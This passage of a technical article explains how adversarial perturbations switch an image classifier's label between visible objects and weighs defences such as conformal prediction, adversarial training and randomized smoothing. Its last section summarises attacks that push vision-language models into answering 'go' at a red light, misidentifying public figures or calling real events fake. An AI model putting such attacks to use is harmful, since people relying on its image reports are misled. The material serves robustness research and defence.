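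A top-k list, which shows the k classes with the highest scores, works with an ordinary classifier. With k = 2, an attacker who wants to hide the dog has to raise a third class above it. But k is fixed in advance, so even a photograph of one object gets a second label, which is usually wrong. The runner-up to "boxer" may also be a similar breed, such as bull mastiff, in which case the list omits the cat even without an attack. Longer lists have room for more objects, but Hu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both pushed visible objects out of a list of three.

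The table shows the invented gradient from earlier applied to four kinds of output. The budget is the largest change to any pixel value, measured on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Output | What hides the dog | Change needed in the logits | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction | the cat scores higher | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Every class with at least 30% | the dog falls below 30% | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| Separate scores, dog at 95% | the dog falls below 50% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
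| List of two | a third class scores higher than the dog | 12.0 | 2.0 |

The last row is probably too favourable to the defender, because it uses a logit of zero for every class other than the two competing ones. A similar breed of dog would usually score much higher.

An object detector labels each object separately, so it doesn't have to choose between the dog and the cat either. In the website filter described earlier, a detector would report both the revolver and the coffee mug, so promoting the mug would no longer help the attacker. The attacker would have to make the revolver's box disappear or change its label. Li and Shafto's attacks did both, though mostly with noise that a person would see.

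### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction lets the length of the list vary and guarantees how often the list contains the label on file. Someone sets aside, say, 999 labelled photographs that the classifier has not trained on and records the probability it gives each photograph's label. The 100th lowest of these probabilities becomes the threshold. For a new photograph, the list, called the prediction set, contains every class whose probability is at least the threshold.

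The guarantee comes from counting. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, the probability of its label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It misses the threshold only in the lowest 100 places, so the set contains the label 90% of the time. In general,

P(the set contains the label on file) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the user has chosen, here 10%.

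The guarantee covers one label per photograph, and only on average over all photographs. Suppose that 80% of photographs show one object, which the classifier names with near certainty. The other 20% show a dog and a cat, to which the classifier gives probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the label on file is the more probable animal in 55% of these. The label on file then has a probability of 45% in 9% of all photographs and 55% in another 11%, so the threshold is 55%. The sets contain the label on file in 80% + 11% = 91% of photographs, which satisfies the guarantee, but the set for every photograph of two animals contains only the more probable one. An attacker who swaps the two probabilities therefore changes the set from {dog} to {cat}.

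An attack breaks even the guarantee for one label, because the altered photograph no longer comes from the same distribution as the others. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with showing this in 2022 for perturbations of limited ℓ2 norm.

Robust versions of conformal prediction account for the worst possible attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) explains that they rely on provable bounds on how far an attack can move each class's score. A class stays in the prediction set if its score before the attack could have reached the threshold.

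Suppose the threshold is 40% and the classifier gives the unaltered photograph 55% for dog and 45% for cat, so the set contains both animals. An attack that shifts the margin by 1 lowers the dog's score to 31%, and the ordinary set shrinks to {cat}. If the attacker's budget allows a shift of up to 1, the robust set keeps the dog because its score could have been 55% before the attack.

This protects images with two objects better than the basic guarantee suggests. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) notes that under most such methods, the robust set for the attacked image includes the entire ordinary set for the original. If both animals were in the ordinary set, no attack within the budget can remove either. The paper's own method, which uses a single random sample, lacks this property because it guarantees coverage of attacked images on average instead of for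 each image. It could therefore omit the dog for a particular photograph and still meet its guarantee.

Robust prediction sets tend to be larger, and an attacker can exploit that. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that maximizes the expected set size without knowing the defender's threshold. A set of 40 classes may well include both the dog and the cat, but it would be nearly useless for a filter or a hospital queue.

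### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the output alone and changes the network's weights. At each training step, the program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images:

minimise over the weights: average of [ largest L(x + δ, y) with no entry of δ above ε ]

Researchers report both clean and robust accuracy for such a network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) defines clean accuracy as accuracy on the original images and robust accuracy as accuracy on attacked ones. The standard test of robust accuracy is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks.

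*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of all 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for a budget of 4 levels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures at the same budget for four models on a sample of 1,000 validation images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4 levels |
|---|---|---|
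| Best on RobustBench (a version of Swin-L) | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Average of the 30 on RobustBench | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| Swin-L, Reznik and colleagues | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, Reznik and colleagues | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B/16, Reznik and colleagues | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-101, Reznik and colleagues | 71.0% | 42.2% |

The training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel found that the 30 models scored on average 8.5 percentage points below ordinarily trained networks of the same design, and 17.9 points below the best ordinary model. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

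None of these figures is specific to multi-object images. Only one label per photograph is scored as correct, so a switch from that label to another object in the photograph counts as a failure. The best model on the leaderboard loses 16.7 points of accuracy under attack. At least a seventh of the validation images have more than one correct label, so label switches could account for most of that loss or very little of it.

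Adversarial training may protect near ties less. It can make the scores less sensitive to each pixel or widen the margin. But if the training labels for pictures of a boxer and a tiger cat split 55 to 45, training on them does not favour a wider margin between the two. With a margin of 0.2, the gradient's ℓ1 norm would have to fall from 1,505 in the invented example to about 13 for the label to survive a change of 4 levels.

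Robust training also doesn't ensure that a network resolves a conflict between two classes the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 artificial images, each designed to make one robust classifier prefer one class, such as "lion", and another classifier prefer a different class, such as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make them disagree with another model. By comparison, the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

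The four classifiers' average agreement with participants had to be 50%, however good they were, because the two models compared on each image disagree and exactly one of them matches each person's choice. None of the four was clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These images blend two classes and are not photographs of two objects, so they offer only indirect evidence about the dog and the cat.

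One variant of adversarial training recovers some of the lost accuracy by masking the important pixels of each training image and attacking only the rest. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, report that it raised clean accuracy and left robustness largely intact on small photographs and pictures of birds. If an image had two objects and the mask protected only the dog, training would never include an attack that weakens the evidence on the dog itself, which is one of the three routes to a label switch. Redgrave and Czajka also found that people almost always miss the smallest perturbations, so a human reviewer is unlikely to notice a switch that needs a perturbation of less than one level.

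### Randomized smoothing

Robust accuracy only measures resistance to the attacks in the test, and a better attack could lower it. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Randomized smoothing provides one for any classifier. It classifies many copies of the photograph, each with different Gaussian noise added, and reports the most common class.

Let p(A) be the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to the most frequent class, p(B) the share for the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer cannot change as long as the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is below the certified radius

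R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p(A)) − Φ⁻¹(p(B))]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, giving 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99.

A perturbation of length r shifts every noisy copy by r. At worst, this lowers the top label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(A)) − r/σ) and raises the second label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(B)) + r/σ). Setting the two shares equal and solving for r gives the formula for R.

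With σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give a radius of 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16. If the dog gets 0.52 and the cat 0.47, the radius is 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.075) = 0.03, about 37 times smaller. A perturbation of length 0.03, spread evenly over the photograph's 150,528 values, changes each one by 0.02 of a level. One of length 1.16 changes each value by only about three quarters of a level, while changing every value by 4 levels takes a length of 6.1.

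More noise doesn't solve the problem for near ties. Suppose only two classes compete and the margin m changes linearly with the pixels, with gradient g. Then

p(A) = Φ( m / (σ·‖g‖₂) ), and so R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p(A)) = m / ‖g‖₂

The noise level σ cancels out, leaving a radius equal to the length of the shortest perturbation that closes the margin. The radius is small because a small perturbation can switch the label. Real networks are not linear, and noise with σ = 0.5, or about 128 levels, greatly changes what they can recognise. Even so, no valid certified radius can exceed the distance to the nearest label switch.

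Smoothing can still reveal a near tie. The prediction method in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) classifies noisy copies of each image and ranks the classes by count. It abstains if the counts of neighbouring classes are too close to order reliably, so a user who sees an abstention knows that the top prediction was not a clear winner. The method needs a lot of computation, however, because by default it classifies 100,000 copies of each image.

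### Certificates for a list of labels

Jia and colleagues extend the proof from the single most frequent class to the k most frequent. For the dog and the cat, this can certify that both stay in the top two, even when certifying which comes first is nearly impossible.

Suppose the dog gets a share of 0.52, the cat 0.47 and one other class the remaining 0.01. To remove the cat from the list, an attacker has to leave two classes above it. The dog is there already, so the third class has to catch up with the cat, and in the worst case this happens when

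Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.47) − r/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + r/σ)

With σ = 0.5, the solution is r = 0.56. The same calculation for the dog gives 0.59, so both labels stay in the list under any perturbation shorter than 0.56, about 18 times the radius for the top prediction alone. The full formula also includes a calculation based on the combined share of the cat's two rivals. In this example, that gives a smaller radius of 0.18, but the proof holds for the larger radius, so the defender can use it.

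For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Jia and colleagues could certify the correct label against all perturbations shorter than 0.5 for these shares of images:

| List length | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 57.8% |
| 5 | 62.8% |

These figures measure whether one label per photograph stays in the list, so they don't show how often two correct labels would both stay. Some of the improvement with longer lists may come from photographs with several objects, and some from similar classes, such as breeds of dog. Neither the certificate nor Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed standard protects a program that uses only the first entry.

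### Defences of the saliency map

Defences that protect explanation maps can stop an attacker from manipulating the map for "cat", but if the attacker switches the reported label from "dog" to "cat", the screen still shows the cat map instead of the dog map.

One way to average out the attack is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their saliency maps. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, use the median instead, because a few extreme maps can distort an average. If nine noisy copies give a pixel an importance of 0.1 and one gives it 1.0, the average is 0.19 but the median is 0.1.

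The median also allows an exact statistical test. If a pixel's true median were 0.5 or lower, the chance that it scores above 0.5 in at least nine of ten noisy copies would be no more than 11/1,024, or about 1%. Gan and colleagues use such tests to mark pixels as significantly important or unimportant. They report that the method helps against attacks that change only the map or only the label, and against attackers who know about the defence. On the photograph of the dog and the cat, however, a perfectly restored map for "tiger cat" would highlight the cat and make the switched label look well supported.

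Another approach is to train the network so that its maps are harder to manipulate. Dombrowski and colleagues instead drew the map with a smooth softplus in place of each ReLU. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, object that attackers had already manipulated maps on networks with softplus units. Replacing the units is therefore not enough by itself, though stronger smoothing might still work, since a softplus with a large β is almost a ReLU.

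The ATEX method fine-tunes the network on extra points around each training image. It creates these points by moving the image at right angles to the gradient, and trains the network to keep its output the same there. If the output changes only along the original gradient, the gradient keeps its direction and the map keeps its pattern. ATEX avoids the computationally intensive second derivatives that training on the maps themselves would need.

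Tang and colleagues tested ATEX against a steering-like attack that tries to raise the importance of a randomly chosen square of 5 by 5 pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, the overlap between the most important pixels before and after the strongest attack was 0.67 with ATEX and 0.50 with softplus alone. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, ATEX did better at the two larger attack budgets but slightly worse at the smallest (0.70 against 0.73). Both datasets consist of tiny pictures of single items, so the results may not carry over to ImageNet photographs.

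Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, protect the ranking of the pixels instead of their exact values. They argue that people look mainly at the brightest parts of a map, which the usual distance measures don't capture. In one example, an altered map that was closer to the original by such a measure kept only 36% of its top 50 pixels, while a more distant one kept 92%. Their training method widens the gap in importance between the top pixels and the rest, and reduces how quickly that gap can change. For pixels i and j, with importance I and its derivatives H, they prove that

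average gap nearby ≥ I(i) − I(j) − (ε/2) · ‖H(i) − H(j)‖₂

Despite the word "provable" in the title, this formula doesn't guarantee that the ranking for a single photograph holds everywhere within the budget. The average gap can be positive even if the ranking reverses at some point, and an attacker needs only one such point. The analysis also assumes the attacker must keep the predicted class unchanged, so it doesn't cover a label switch.

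### Checking each object separately

A defender can also check the prediction by classifying each object separately. A segmentation model finds the objects, and the classifier labels a cutout of each one. If the whole photograph gets the label "tiger cat" but one cutout gets "boxer" with high confidence, the user learns that the single label left out an object.

In the earlier example, removing the cat raises the dog's margin from 0.2 to 10. An attacker who also wants the dog's cutout labelled "tiger cat" would have to move the margin 50 times as far. A perturbation just large enough to switch the whole photograph's label would probably not change the cutout's.

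The check can fail before the classifier runs, since an attacker who fools the segmentation model can make the dog's mask disappear. Cutting out an object also removes its surroundings and leaves an artificial edge, which may cause new mistakes. A cutout of a keyboard still contains the space bar. More importantly, the check detects any photograph with two answers, attacked or not, so an unaltered photograph of the dog and the cat gives the same two cutouts with the same two labels. The check is most useful when the program acts on the full list of objects, for instance by blocking any picture with a cutout labelled "revolver".

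### Models that describe the picture in words

A vision-language model answers a text prompt about an image in words, so it can describe the photograph as a boxer beside a tiger cat. Like a list of labels, such a description helps against an attack that only selects among visible objects, provided that the prompt lets the model name both animals. If the prompt asks for the main animal in one word, the model again has to choose between them.

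A vision language model chooses its next word much as a classifier chooses a label. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, an attacker with full access to the model PaliGemma 2 gives it a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" The model assigns a score, or logit, to every word or word fragment it could produce next. The attack lowers the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "go", which is a margin in the sense used here. After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6. The same method also made the model answer "eject", a word the designers of such a system might never have considered.

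The light in the picture is red, so "go" is false. This attack makes the model report something that isn't in the image, whereas a label switch makes it report a different object that is. A complete description protects against a label switch because it includes the object that the attacker wants to leave out. It doesn't protect against this attack, since the model can describe in full detail a scene that the picture doesn't show.

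Attackers can make commercial models respond to an image as if it showed content the attacker chose, without access to the models' weights. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered photographs using projected gradient descent on several public versions of CLIP, which represent each image as a vector. The attack moves a photograph's vector towards that of a target image or phrase, usually changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels. They then gave the altered photographs to commercial models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

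In one test, researchers altered photographs of ten public figures to make each pass for each of the other nine, producing 90 images. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people, so the test used four other models.

| Model | Named the intended person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
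| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

In another test, the researchers perturbed eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the moon landing, to move them towards the phrase "fake news". The share of answers that called the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini image model. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models read the text. For boxes of medicine, the researchers raised the perturbation budget to 32 levels.

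All of these targets were absent from the picture, so the success rates do not directly apply to a choice between a visible dog and a visible cat. The two columns still show that hiding the real person was much easier than replacing them with a chosen one. Making a model mention only the cat may be easier for the same reason, since the attacker has to hide the dog but doesn't have to add anything. However, an attack on the whole image's vector might hide the cat as well. Babadi and Karimipour's X-Shift can redirect CLIP's map from one region of a photograph to another, but it leaves the prediction unchanged.

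Checking an image with a second system may not reveal a label switch, because the same perturbation can fool both systems. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.
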